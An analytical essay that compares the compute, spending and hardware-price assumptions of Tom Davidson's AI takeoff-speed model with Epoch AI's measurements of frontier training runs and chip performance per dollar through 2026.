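# Compute and hardware assumptions in Tom Davidson's AI takeoff model, compared with observed trends

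## What the model assumed about compute and hardware

Takeoff speed is the time AI takes to go from doing a modest part of human work to doing nearly all of it. Tom Davidson built an economic model to estimate it while at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). His draft report dates from January 2023, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Open Philanthropy published its summary that June.

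In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how many years will pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that an organisation could make the necessary changes within a year. Davidson's simulations gave a median of about three years.

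Davidson's model builds on *Bio Anchors*, an earlier Open Philanthropy report by Ajeya Cotra. *Bio Anchors* used comparisons with biological systems and trends in machine learning to estimate the computation needed to train an AI with roughly human abilities, then projected when a training run would reach that size. Davidson kept this approach and added a second, lower threshold for AI that can do 20% of tasks. In the best-guess scenario, the lower threshold is 1e32 FLOP and the upper one is 1e36. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and 1e32 means a 1 followed by 32 zeros.) Takeoff speed depends on how quickly the largest training run can grow by a factor of 10,000.

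Cotra extrapolated past trends to answer the growth question. Davidson instead simulated the growth, allowing investment to speed up and AI to contribute to its own development. The research institute Epoch AI wrote the code for this simulation, called the Full Takeoff Model, and put a version online where visitors can change the inputs, as its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes.

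### The identity and its growth rates

Everything about compute in the model hangs on one multiplication, which Davidson writes as follows:

effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP/$ × dollars spent on the run

Software here means the efficiency of training algorithms relative to those of 2020. If algorithms become twice as efficient, each physical FLOP is worth two. FLOP/$ is the amount of computation that an inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. Davidson splits the last term again:

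dollars spent on the run = global spending on chips × global share

The global share is the fraction of the world's available AI computation used in the largest training run. Excluding software leaves physical compute, the quantity that outside researchers can estimate from chip counts and training times.

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson uses "global spending on chips" as a stand-in for the number of chips in the world, and FLOP/$ as a stand-in for the computation each chip performs. Davidson expected that once demand took off, factories and chip design, rather than money, would limit the supply of compute. The model therefore ignores the higher prices that buyers would pay in a shortage. If NVIDIA, the main designer of AI chips, doubled its revenue by doubling its prices, global spending on chips would not grow in Davidson's sense.

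All of Davidson's percentages are instantaneous growth rates. A quantity growing at rate g multiplies by e^g in a year and doubles in about 0.69/g years. This is close to ordinary annual growth at low rates (22% means multiplying by 1.25) but much faster at high rates (75% means multiplying by 2.1, and 110% by 3). The convention is convenient because the growth rates of multiplied quantities add. If spending grows at 22% and a share grows at 75%, their product grows at 97%, so it multiplies by 2.6 each year.

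| Quantity | Assumption | Multiple per year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run in 2022 | 2e24 to 3e24 FLOP (Google's PaLM) | n/a |
| Cost of the largest run, 2022 to 2030 | from about $10 million to about $4 billion | 2.1 |
| Global spending on chips after wake-up | 22%; below 10% or above 40% would be a surprise | 1.25 |
| Global share after wake-up | about 75%, up to a ceiling of about 10% of world compute | 2.1 |
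| FLOP/$ | doubling about every 3 years at first | 1.3 |
| Wake-up | when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks | n/a |

The *Takeoff speeds report* describes these numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data" and gives them to two significant figures only to avoid losing information in rounding.

### Where the numbers came from

The model's investment assumptions depend on "wake-up", the point at which governments, large technology companies and militaries recognise how much AI could earn and begin investing as fast as they can. Davidson reasoned that AI short of full human ability could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy, while the AI chip market in 2022 was worth perhaps $20 billion, and that someone would eventually notice the gap. In the simulation, wake-up occurs when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. Davidson values each 1% of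 tasks at roughly $500 billion a year, so the threshold is around $3 trillion a year.

The model simplifies wake-up to a single moment, and Davidson calls its treatment of investment "hacky". The Astral Codex Ten essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* puts Davidson's guess for the date at about 2034. It argues that this is far too late, and that the real process is gradual and had already begun when the essay was written. The date matters when comparing the model with data because the model uses different growth rates before and after it.

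To estimate how fast chip production would grow after wake-up, the *Takeoff speeds report* relies mainly on three pieces of evidence about how industries expand under strong demand. Revenue at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, grew 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and 29% a year in the last two of those years. Munitions output in the countries fighting the Second World War mostly grew 20% to 45% a year. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, and if the number of factories doubled in that time, production would grow 14% to 35% a year.

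Davidson left the TSMC range almost unchanged, at 15–30%, and lowered the munitions range to 20–30% and the factory range to 10–25%. Averaging the three midpoints gave 22%. Both cuts had sensible reasons. Wartime governments converted existing factories to munitions, but nobody can convert a car plant to make leading-edge chips. Davidson also thought it optimistic to assume that the number of chip factories could double in the time it takes to build one. TSMC's growth might overstate what the whole industry could achieve, because the company can hire experts away from rivals, or understate it, because buyers would be willing to pay much more after wake-up. Growth above 40% would mean doubling production in less than 21 months, which Davidson thought very quick for such a complicated process.

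The market for AI chips was already growing at about 30% a year, which suggested a rate higher than 22%. Davidson gave this little weight because he thought AI chips were probably displacing other chips on existing production lines, which cannot continue once AI chips make up most of the output. This is a fair point about the long run, but the $20 billion AI chip market was less than 4% of the semiconductor industry's $550 billion revenue, so there was plenty of room for more displacement. The 22% is best read as a guess about growth in the industry's total capacity, and AI chips could grow faster than that for years without proving it wrong.

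The global share differs in that it can rise quickly but then has to stop. Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, spent about ten hours estimating the world's computing capacity for Davidson. Based on Lohn's figures, the world's discrete graphics processors (the separate chips that do most AI work, unlike the graphics circuits built into laptops) could perform about 2e28 FLOP if they ran continuously for a year. Adding the processors in phones and other devices raises the total to about 2e29. Davidson warned that either number could be wrong by a factor of ten.

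PaLM therefore used roughly 0.01% of what the graphics processors could do in a year. Davidson set the realistic ceiling at 10%, which a developer could reach by running 30% of the world's compute for four months. By these figures, the share could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in 2022. Davidson expected it to grow about a hundredfold by 2030, leaving a further factor of 10 to 100 for the years after wake-up.

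Davidson's estimate of how fast the share could then rise was mostly guesswork. He estimated that it grew at about 150% a year, or tenfold every 18 months, from 2012 to 2018. He expected slower growth in future because spreading one training run efficiently over ever more chips would take engineering work, and because manufacturers would have to switch production lines to AI chips.

The share matters for takeoff because growing it requires no new factories. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a case in which one company buys most of the output of TSMC or NVIDIA for a year and trains a model with 100 times the compute of any before it. If that happened just as AI was becoming economically important, takeoff could be very short. Davidson draws the counter-intuitive conclusion that scaling up training runs early removes this danger, because it uses up the share's room to grow before AI becomes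 very capable. He does not conclude that developers should scale up early, because doing so might also bring wake-up forward.

Davidson gives two nearly equal figures for recent progress in FLOP/$, a doubling about every three years (a rate of 23%) and a growth rate of about 25%. After wake-up, extra spending on hardware research eventually raises the rate to as much as 88%, but the full effect takes more than a decade, so the old pace is a good approximation for the first years after wake-up.

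### The growth in physical compute that follows

Most of Davidson's summary figures are for effective compute, which includes software progress. The physical compute figures below are calculated from his inputs, and he did not publish them in this form.

The text of the *Takeoff speeds report* gives no growth rate for the years before wake-up, and Epoch AI's public code repository, *Full Takeoff Model*, reads the simulation's exact inputs from a separate spreadsheet. The path here is therefore inferred from the report's text, mainly from a footnote that has the cost of the largest run rising from PaLM's $10 million to about $4 billion in 2030. That is a 400-fold increase in eight years, or 2.1 times a year. With FLOP/$ doubling every three years, physical compute grows about 2.7 times a year. Starting from 2.5e24 FLOP in April 2022, when Google announced PaLM, the largest run would reach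 about 6e25 FLOP by mid-2025 and about 2.5e26 by the end of 2026.

If wake-up has not happened by 2030, the simulation holds the largest training run's share of the world's compute constant until it does, so the run grows only as fast as the world's compute. Davidson guessed that spending on graphics processors would rise about fivefold by 2030. At that pace, physical compute in the largest run would grow by roughly half each year. A wake-up in 2034 would therefore follow several years of slow growth.

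After wake-up, the annual growth rates of 22% for chip spending, 75% for the share and 25% for FLOP/$ add up to 122%, or about 3.4 times a year. At 75% a year, the share grows tenfold in about three years, so it reaches its ceiling by then if only a factor of ten remains. After that, only the number and quality of chips can grow, and the rate falls to 47%, or about 1.6 times a year, until better hardware research or AI's own contribution raises it.

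Wake-up changes spending growth less at first than one might expect. Spending on the largest training run was already more than doubling every year on the path to 2030, and after wake-up it grows 2.6-fold a year. On these numbers, wake-up mainly lifts a limit on how high spending can go.

The 75% figure is itself uncertain. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives 75% in both the opening summary and the closing list of its investment section, but its argument for a number leads to a tenfold rise every two years, which is 110%. In the published summary, Davidson writes that the share will grow about threefold a year, which is also 110%, but gives the growth rate in brackets as 72%, which is only a doubling. At 110%, physical compute after wake-up would grow about 4.8-fold a year instead of 3.4-fold.

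Davidson probably meant to keep the lower figure. The published summary puts the initial growth of effective compute at about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Adding Davidson's 31% for software to the 122% gives 0.66, which rounds to 0.7, whereas a share growing at 110% would give 0.8. The full document also shows signs of revision elsewhere. One passage gives the cap on global chip spending as 10% of world output, then introduces an explanation of why the cap is 30%.

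Of these guesses, growth in the share creates the most uncertainty about compute, judging by Davidson's stated ranges. Davidson found anything from 55% to 450% conceivable, and the top of that range would multiply the largest run by more than 100 within a year if there were room left under the ceiling. Raising the growth of chip spending from 10% to 40% only moves the result after wake-up from 3.0 to 4.1 times a year. But neither growth rate is among the seven inputs that Davidson lists as mattering most for takeoff speed, which begin with the compute needed to train human-level AI and the distance between the 20% and 100% thresholds.

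*Bio Anchors* assumes slower growth than Davidson's model. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Cotra's best guess is that spending on the largest training run and FLOP/$ each grow at 28%, for a combined rate of 56%, or about 1.75 times a year. Once spending reaches 1% of American GDP, its growth drops to 3%, and physical compute then grows less than 1.4 times a year. Davidson assumes that spending keeps growing at 22% beyond that point, until a single run costs about 1% of world GDP.

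The gap between the two forecasts is smaller for the 2020s than these rates suggest. Davidson describes the $4 billion run in 2030 as in line with Cotra's projections. At 28% annual growth, a $10 million run in 2022 would cost under $100 million by 2030, so Cotra's forecast could reach $4 billion only if it started at over $400 million. Her forecast therefore starts higher and grows more slowly than Davidson's, which starts from PaLM's actual cost, and the two meet around 2030.

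Davidson's numbers look cautious, though, compared with the historical record. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides presenting the work, cites Epoch AI's finding that compute in the largest training runs had grown by about 0.6 orders of magnitude (a factor of four) a year over the previous decade. Higher spending accounted for 0.5 of that and cheaper compute for 0.1. For the takeoff period, the slides assume 0.3 from spending and 0.2 from cheaper compute, or about 3.2 times a year, even with AI helping to design the hardware. Both the 2.7 times a year inferred for the 2020s and the 3.4 times after wake-up are below the historical trend, which Davidson already knew. According to the slides, spending might grow more slowly because developers would reach the limits of their budgets or of the world's supply of AI chips.

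## The largest training runs, from PaLM to 2026

Davidson's model starts from PaLM, which held the record for training compute at about 2.5e24 FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, two months after Davidson's draft and three months before the published summary. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1e25 FLOP to train, about eight times as much as PaLM. Davidson's inputs for the years before wake-up imply that no run would have reached that size until mid-2024. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or hardware, so Davidson could not have given a firm figure for its training compute at the time.

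Google's Gemini Ultra set the record for training compute in December 2023, with about 5e25 FLOP, and held it for fourteen months. The largest 2024 runs for which Epoch AI has an estimate, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, used 3.8e25 FLOP each. In February 2025, xAI released Grok 3, which used 4.6e26 FLOP, about nine times as much as Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok 3 as the first model above 1e26 FLOP.

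xAI followed it in July 2025 with Grok 4, which took about 5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts the run at 246 million H100-hours (an H100-hour is one NVIDIA H100 chip working for an hour) and its cost at about $490 million. As late as September 2026, Epoch AI still gave Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

| Largest known run | Date | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Implied path at that date | Estimate ÷ path |
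|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | April 2022 | about 2.5e24 | 2.5e24 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 6e24 | 3 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5e25 | 1.3e25 | 4 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 4e25 | 11 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | 6e25 | 8 |
| Still Grok 4 | December 2026 | 5e26 | 2.5e26 | 2 |

Grok 4's training compute was about eight times the path's level when it came out. The path does not reach Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP until around September 2027, a little over two years after its release. Most of the gap comes from spending. Under Davidson's figures, the largest run in mid-2025 would cost about $115 million, and Grok 4 cost roughly four times that. xAI also got about twice as many FLOP per dollar as in Davidson's figures, though the $10 million figure for PaLM was rough.

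### How Epoch AI estimates a run

The most reliable estimates of training compute are for models whose developers publish the parameter count (the number of values set during training) and the amount of training text. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the training run took about 6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13 = 3.8e25 FLOP.

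When a developer keeps those numbers private, Epoch AI may still know roughly which chips it used and for how long. It then multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they achieved and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute this way. It did the same for Grok 4, but started from what xAI had disclosed about Grok 3 and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements "are often vague".

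The Grok 4 estimate also looks a little high. An H100 performs at most about 1e15 FLOP per second, so 246 million H100-hours could produce at most about 9e26 FLOP. A total of 5e26 would mean the chips averaged more than half their peak speed. Meta reported about 40% of peak for Llama 3.1 405B, and at that rate Grok 4 would come to 3.5e26. Grok 3 would then keep the record, but Grok 4 would still be almost six times Davidson's path.

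When a developer discloses nothing useful about a language model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's scores on standard benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knows. Each curve gives one estimate for the undisclosed model, and Epoch AI takes the median.

Epoch AI tested the method on models whose training compute it already knew, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The method estimated 4.6e24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which actually used 1.0e24, and 2.6e25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, which is about a third too low.

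An error of this size matters a great deal when deciding which of two recent models used more compute, though it matters little when comparing GPT-3 with Grok 4, which are more than a thousandfold apart. For example, Epoch AI's estimate from test scores for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, is 6.4e25 FLOP, which would cost about $60 million at Grok 4's price per FLOP. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-4.5 only slightly below Grok 4's. The higher cost is more plausible because OpenAI had been raising training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT, so half a step up from GPT-4 would be about 2e26 FLOP.

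The test-score method also becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. A newer model gets the same score with less compute, so the curves overstate how much it used. For this reason, Epoch AI did not apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. Epoch AI also leaves out "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which do better on tests by computing for longer when they answer. Nearly every leading model of 2026 uses improved algorithms, longer computation when answering, or both.

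### How fast compute grew, and why

Individual records are a noisy guide to growth, so Epoch AI fits trends to many models at once. In May 2024, it summarised the growth of training compute as 4 to 5 times a year, based on several overlapping samples. "Notable" models are those that are highly cited, widely used, historically important or state of the art when published. The "ten largest" are those that ranked in the top ten by compute on release. The last row of the table is Epoch AI's current figure, from 2026.

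| Sample | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5 to 11.8 |
| Ten largest models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Ten largest models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| Frontier language models | since 2020 | about 5× | 4 to 6 |

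All the central estimates are well above the 2.7 times a year that Davidson's inputs imply before wake-up, and also above the 3.4 they imply just after it. One of the lowest, 4.2 times a year for the ten largest models since 2018, depends on Epoch AI's judgement call to leave out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind Go programs that used most of their compute to simulate games. With both included, growth since 2018 drops to 3.3 times a year, about the same as Davidson's rate just after wake-up.

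Epoch AI also tested its summary by projecting forward from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with 3e23 FLOP and released in May 2020. Growth of 4 times a year would give 1e25 FLOP by GPT-4's release and 4e25 by Gemini Ultra's. Growth of 5 times a year would give 3e25 and 8e25. The estimates for the two models, 2e25 and 5e25, fall between these projections.

Epoch AI split the growth into three parts, using the ten largest models at each date since 2018. The number of chips in a run grew by a factor of 1.7 a year, the length of the run by 1.5, and the speed of each chip by 1.4. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40%, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Developers may also have become slightly better at keeping their chips busy, but Epoch AI had data on this for only 22 models and left it out.

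In Davidson's terms, using more chips and running them for longer both count as spending. Together they grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year. Davidson expected spending on the largest run to grow at that same rate after wake-up, but most of the data come from before any plausible wake-up date.

Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, measured spending more directly by adding the cost of energy to the part of the hardware's value that each run used up. By this measure, the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Davidson's growth factors of 2.1 before wake-up and 2.6 after it both fall within that interval.

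Davidson's spending assumption was close to the long-run trend, but spending has grown faster since PaLM. Training cost rose from $10 million for PaLM to $490 million for Grok 4 in just over three years, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. This overstates the growth rate because Grok 4 was unusually expensive. But Epoch AI's report on compute thresholds also uses a historical trend of about 3 times a year for the purchase price of the hardware behind the largest run.

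### Slower growth or hidden growth

If nobody has trained anything larger than Grok 4, the record for training compute has grown 200-fold since April 2022. That averages 5.1 times a year if measured to July 2025, and 3.1 times a year if measured to December 2026. Seventeen months without a new record would therefore make the forecast, which was far too low in July 2025, nearly right. If the record stands until September 2027, the forecast will have caught up completely.

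The same calculation would have been misleading in January 2025. Gemini Ultra still held the record then, and growth since PaLM had averaged 2.9 times a year, very close to the model's rate. A month later, Grok 3 raised the average to 6.2 times a year. The current wait for a new record is only three months longer than the wait before Grok 3.

Even so, another seventeen months of fivefold annual growth would have produced a training run of about 5e27 FLOP by December 2026, ten times the compute used for Grok 4. There are several reasons to think growth really has slowed.

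Training runs cannot keep getting longer. Using 38 frontier language models from 2020 onwards, Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4 times a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). Epoch AI estimates that beyond about nine months, a developer does better to start later, because a shorter run with newer chips and algorithms will overtake the long one. On current trends, developers would reach this limit in May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). After that, training compute would grow about 2.4 times a year from more and faster chips alone, slightly below Davidson's path, unless developers add chips more quickly than before. The limit is probably too far off to explain a pause that began in mid-2025, but it makes a return to fivefold growth harder.

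A better explanation for the pause is that developers found a more useful way to use their compute. A language model learns to predict text in pretraining, then learns to answer questions and carry out tasks in post-training, increasingly by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score for success). Epoch AI writes that pretraining used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, developers learned to use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods give the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

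OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI could improve a smaller model cheaply and, because of competition, did not have time to work out how to do the same at GPT-4.5's scale. GPT-5 was part of a broader pattern, as most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

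Epoch AI expected the slowdown to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would soon use as much compute as pretraining, and further gains would again require larger runs. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but Grok 4 is still the largest on Epoch AI's list of known runs.

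Developers also need their chips for other work. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says a much larger run would probably have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which You calls "pretty irresponsible". OpenAI needs those chips to serve users and run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, which covers experiments as well as final training runs, was about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. If GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4, its final training run accounted for less than a tenth of the 2024 figure.

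The imbalance seems to be even greater at Anthropic. In early December 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, some considerably less. The 1e26 figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that these models include some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress.

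A training run of 1e26 FLOP would cost about $100 million at Grok 4's price per FLOP. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and growing fourfold a year. A typical Claude model therefore accounted for about 1% of one quarter's spending. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, was 3.6e25 FLOP, so the training compute of Anthropic's mainstream models has grown at most threefold in about two years.

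This is the best evidence that growth has slowed, because it comes from a developer rather than an outside estimate. It also casts doubt on Epoch AI's May 2025 projection of about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. If one of the leading developers has mostly stayed below that threshold, Epoch's conservative figure of 10 looks more realistic.

But McCandlish said "most". In the same LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who writes there about AI hardware, points out that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more. Nesov's working figure for Fable 5.0 is 3e26, which would still be less than Grok 4's. The other leading developers have not made comparable statements about their 2026 models.

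OpenAI has published one indirect clue to the size of its recent training runs. In November 2026, it released the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A much larger training run would lower the loss, but so would better algorithms or better data. Another limitation is that OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase.

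In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the simplest explanation is a backlog. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. It also had enough unused computing capacity to scale up several times in quick succession. If so, OpenAI's training compute stalled and then rose steeply, and some of the rise is missing from the public record.

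A run large enough to restore the old trend would have been possible on existing hardware. Bringing average growth since PaLM back to 4 times a year would require training a model with about 1.6e27 FLOP by December 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a single data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, it could perform about 2.2e27 FLOP in three months.

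The evidence fits a real slowdown in the compute behind most leading models better than it fits steady but undisclosed growth. The evidence is much weaker for the single largest run, since one undisclosed model could change the conclusion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Nesov guesses that this run will use about 1.5e27 FLOP. That would be three times the compute of Grok 4 and, if Anthropic finishes the run by mid-2027, about four times above Davidson's path.

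## How much computing a dollar buys

Cheaper computation explains part of Grok 4's lead over Davidson's path, in which FLOP/$ doubles about every three years. Davidson forecast FLOP/$ from the chip industry's research spending rather than by extending a trend line.

### Chip progress as a return on research

The forecast uses what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. Its main rule is that each time cumulative research spending doubles, FLOP/$ doubles r times. To find r for any past period, Davidson divided the growth rate of FLOP/$ by the growth rate of cumulative spending. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives these results, using inflation-adjusted spending on semiconductor research:

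| Period | Growth of cumulative spending | Growth of FLOP/$ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 |
| 1970 to 2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 |
| 2008 to 2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 2006 to 2022, GPUs only | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 |

Davidson preferred this model to a trend line because it accounts for some of the slowdown in hardware progress after 2008. If r had stayed at 7.1, slower spending growth would have cut FLOP/$ growth from 61% to 38%, but FLOP/$ growth fell to 23%. The rest of the slowdown appears in the table as a lower r. Davidson used the GPU figure of 5.2 as his best guess, and the simulation lowers r towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

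Davidson guessed that annual research spending would grow 17% a year after wake-up. American defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. Growth below 8% or above 35% would have surprised him. If cumulative spending grows 17% a year, FLOP/$ grows 5.2 times as fast, at 88% a year, and doubles about every nine months.

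Cumulative research spending takes a long time to grow as fast as annual spending, because decades of earlier research make up most of the total. Suppose the total is growing 5% a year when annual spending starts to grow at 17%. After five years the total is growing at about 8%, and FLOP/$ at 44%. After ten years the figures are about 12% and 61%. Davidson worried that this was too cautious, since governments and companies might respond to wake-up with a sudden jump in research spending, which would shorten the lag.

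The same arithmetic implied that progress would keep slowing during the 2020s. Annual research spending had once grown about 10% a year, but by 2022 it was growing 4% to 5%, and growth in cumulative spending was gradually falling toward that rate. At 4%, the model gives FLOP/$ growth of 21%, or a doubling every 3.3 years.

### What Epoch AI measured

Davidson's GPU figure came from a 2022 study in which Epoch AI compared 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across the whole set, and every 2.07 years among 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used. Among the GPUs that offered the best value in each month, it doubled only every 2.95 years, which is almost exactly Davidson's starting pace. Epoch AI thought the faster trend for machine-learning GPUs partly reflected researchers choosing better chips, and recommended using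 a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

The next estimate, in Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024), was similar and implies a doubling every 2.6 years. As late as October 2024, Davidson's assumption looked only slightly low.

In 2026, Epoch AI measured performance per dollar in a way that more closely reflects what AI companies buy. For 24 kinds of AI chip, it divided the total computing power sold each quarter by the total spent, so widely sold chips counted for more. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. In Davidson's terms, that is an instantaneous rate of 40%, compared with his 23% to 25%. After three years of growth at the measured rate, a dollar buys about 1.6 times as much computation as he assumed.

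Nearly all of the improvement came in the second half of the period. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers mostly chose NVIDIA's H100 and the similar H200. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to the GB200 and GB300, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. By the end of 2025, those two chips accounted for 79% of spending. The trend is a weak basis for a forecast because it covers only one change of generation, and ending it just after that change makes growth look faster.

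However, a longer comparison also shows performance per dollar doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as NVIDIA's P100 from 2016, about nine years earlier. It has roughly 200 times the performance and costs 5.5 times as much after inflation.

### Shorter numbers, faster chips

The 37-fold gain depends heavily on whether the chip stores each number in 32 bits, 16 bits or fewer. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. Epoch AI notes that developers have moved to shorter formats as manufacturers built hardware for them. The table combines chip speeds from another Epoch AI dataset with the 5.5-fold price difference.

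| Arithmetic | P100, FLOP per second | GB300, FLOP per second | Gain per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 9.3e12 | 8e13 | 1.6× | 14 years |
| 16-bit | 1.9e13 | 2.5e15 | 24× | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI's 2026 measure | n/a | n/a | 37× | 1.7 years |

The 32-bit performance per dollar of GPUs for AI has hardly improved since 2016. The 2022 study used 32-bit speeds throughout, which seemed harmless at the time because the 91 GPUs with a 16-bit figure showed a similar trend, with a doubling time of 2.3 years. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also charts 32-bit speeds, but warns that modern AI training typically uses faster, less precise calculations.

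Epoch AI's 2026 measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. This stops a chip from scoring higher simply by using shorter numbers. But the GB300's 16-bit speed is only about 130 times the P100's, which is too little to explain the 200-fold gain. Epoch AI must have rated the GB300 on a shorter format in which it scores higher, presumably 4-bit. The extra speed helps a training run only if the developer can train in that format. Refitting Epoch AI's quarterly figures with the GB300's 16-bit speed lowers the growth rate from 49% a year to about 40%.

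Epoch AI's measure can also err in the other direction. Training compute counts operations regardless of their numerical precision, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training on a chip that runs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast gets twice the FLOP per dollar, but the measure would not change.

### Margins, custom chips and rents

Performance per dollar also depends on the seller's profit. The website Live in the Future uses Epoch AI's estimate that NVIDIA's B200, another Blackwell chip, costs $5,700 to $7,300 to produce. At a selling price of about $35,000, NVIDIA would make about $28,500 per chip. Selling the chip at cost would increase its performance per dollar about fivefold without any engineering progress.

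Google avoids most of this margin by designing its own chips, called TPUs. In Epoch AI's figures, the TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. The comparison favors Google because Epoch AI prices NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay and TPUs at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. The figures favor Amazon's Trainium2 in the same way. These chips raise the average performance per dollar but do not explain its fast growth. Refitting the trend to only the NVIDIA chips that Epoch AI lists separately still gives growth of 48% a year.

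Renting differs from buying because rents respond quickly to demand. As better chips arrive, the rent on an old one should fall. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, cites an index of H100 rents that fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. That is about 29% a year, close to the fall one would expect if new chips offered 40% more performance per dollar each year.

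GPU rental prices then went up. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys chip buyers and cloud companies, reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A dollar therefore rented 28% less computation on the same hardware than five months earlier. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years before. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand for AI agents and for image and video generation. Memory prices were also climbing steeply, and server manufacturers raised their prices by more than their component costs had risen.

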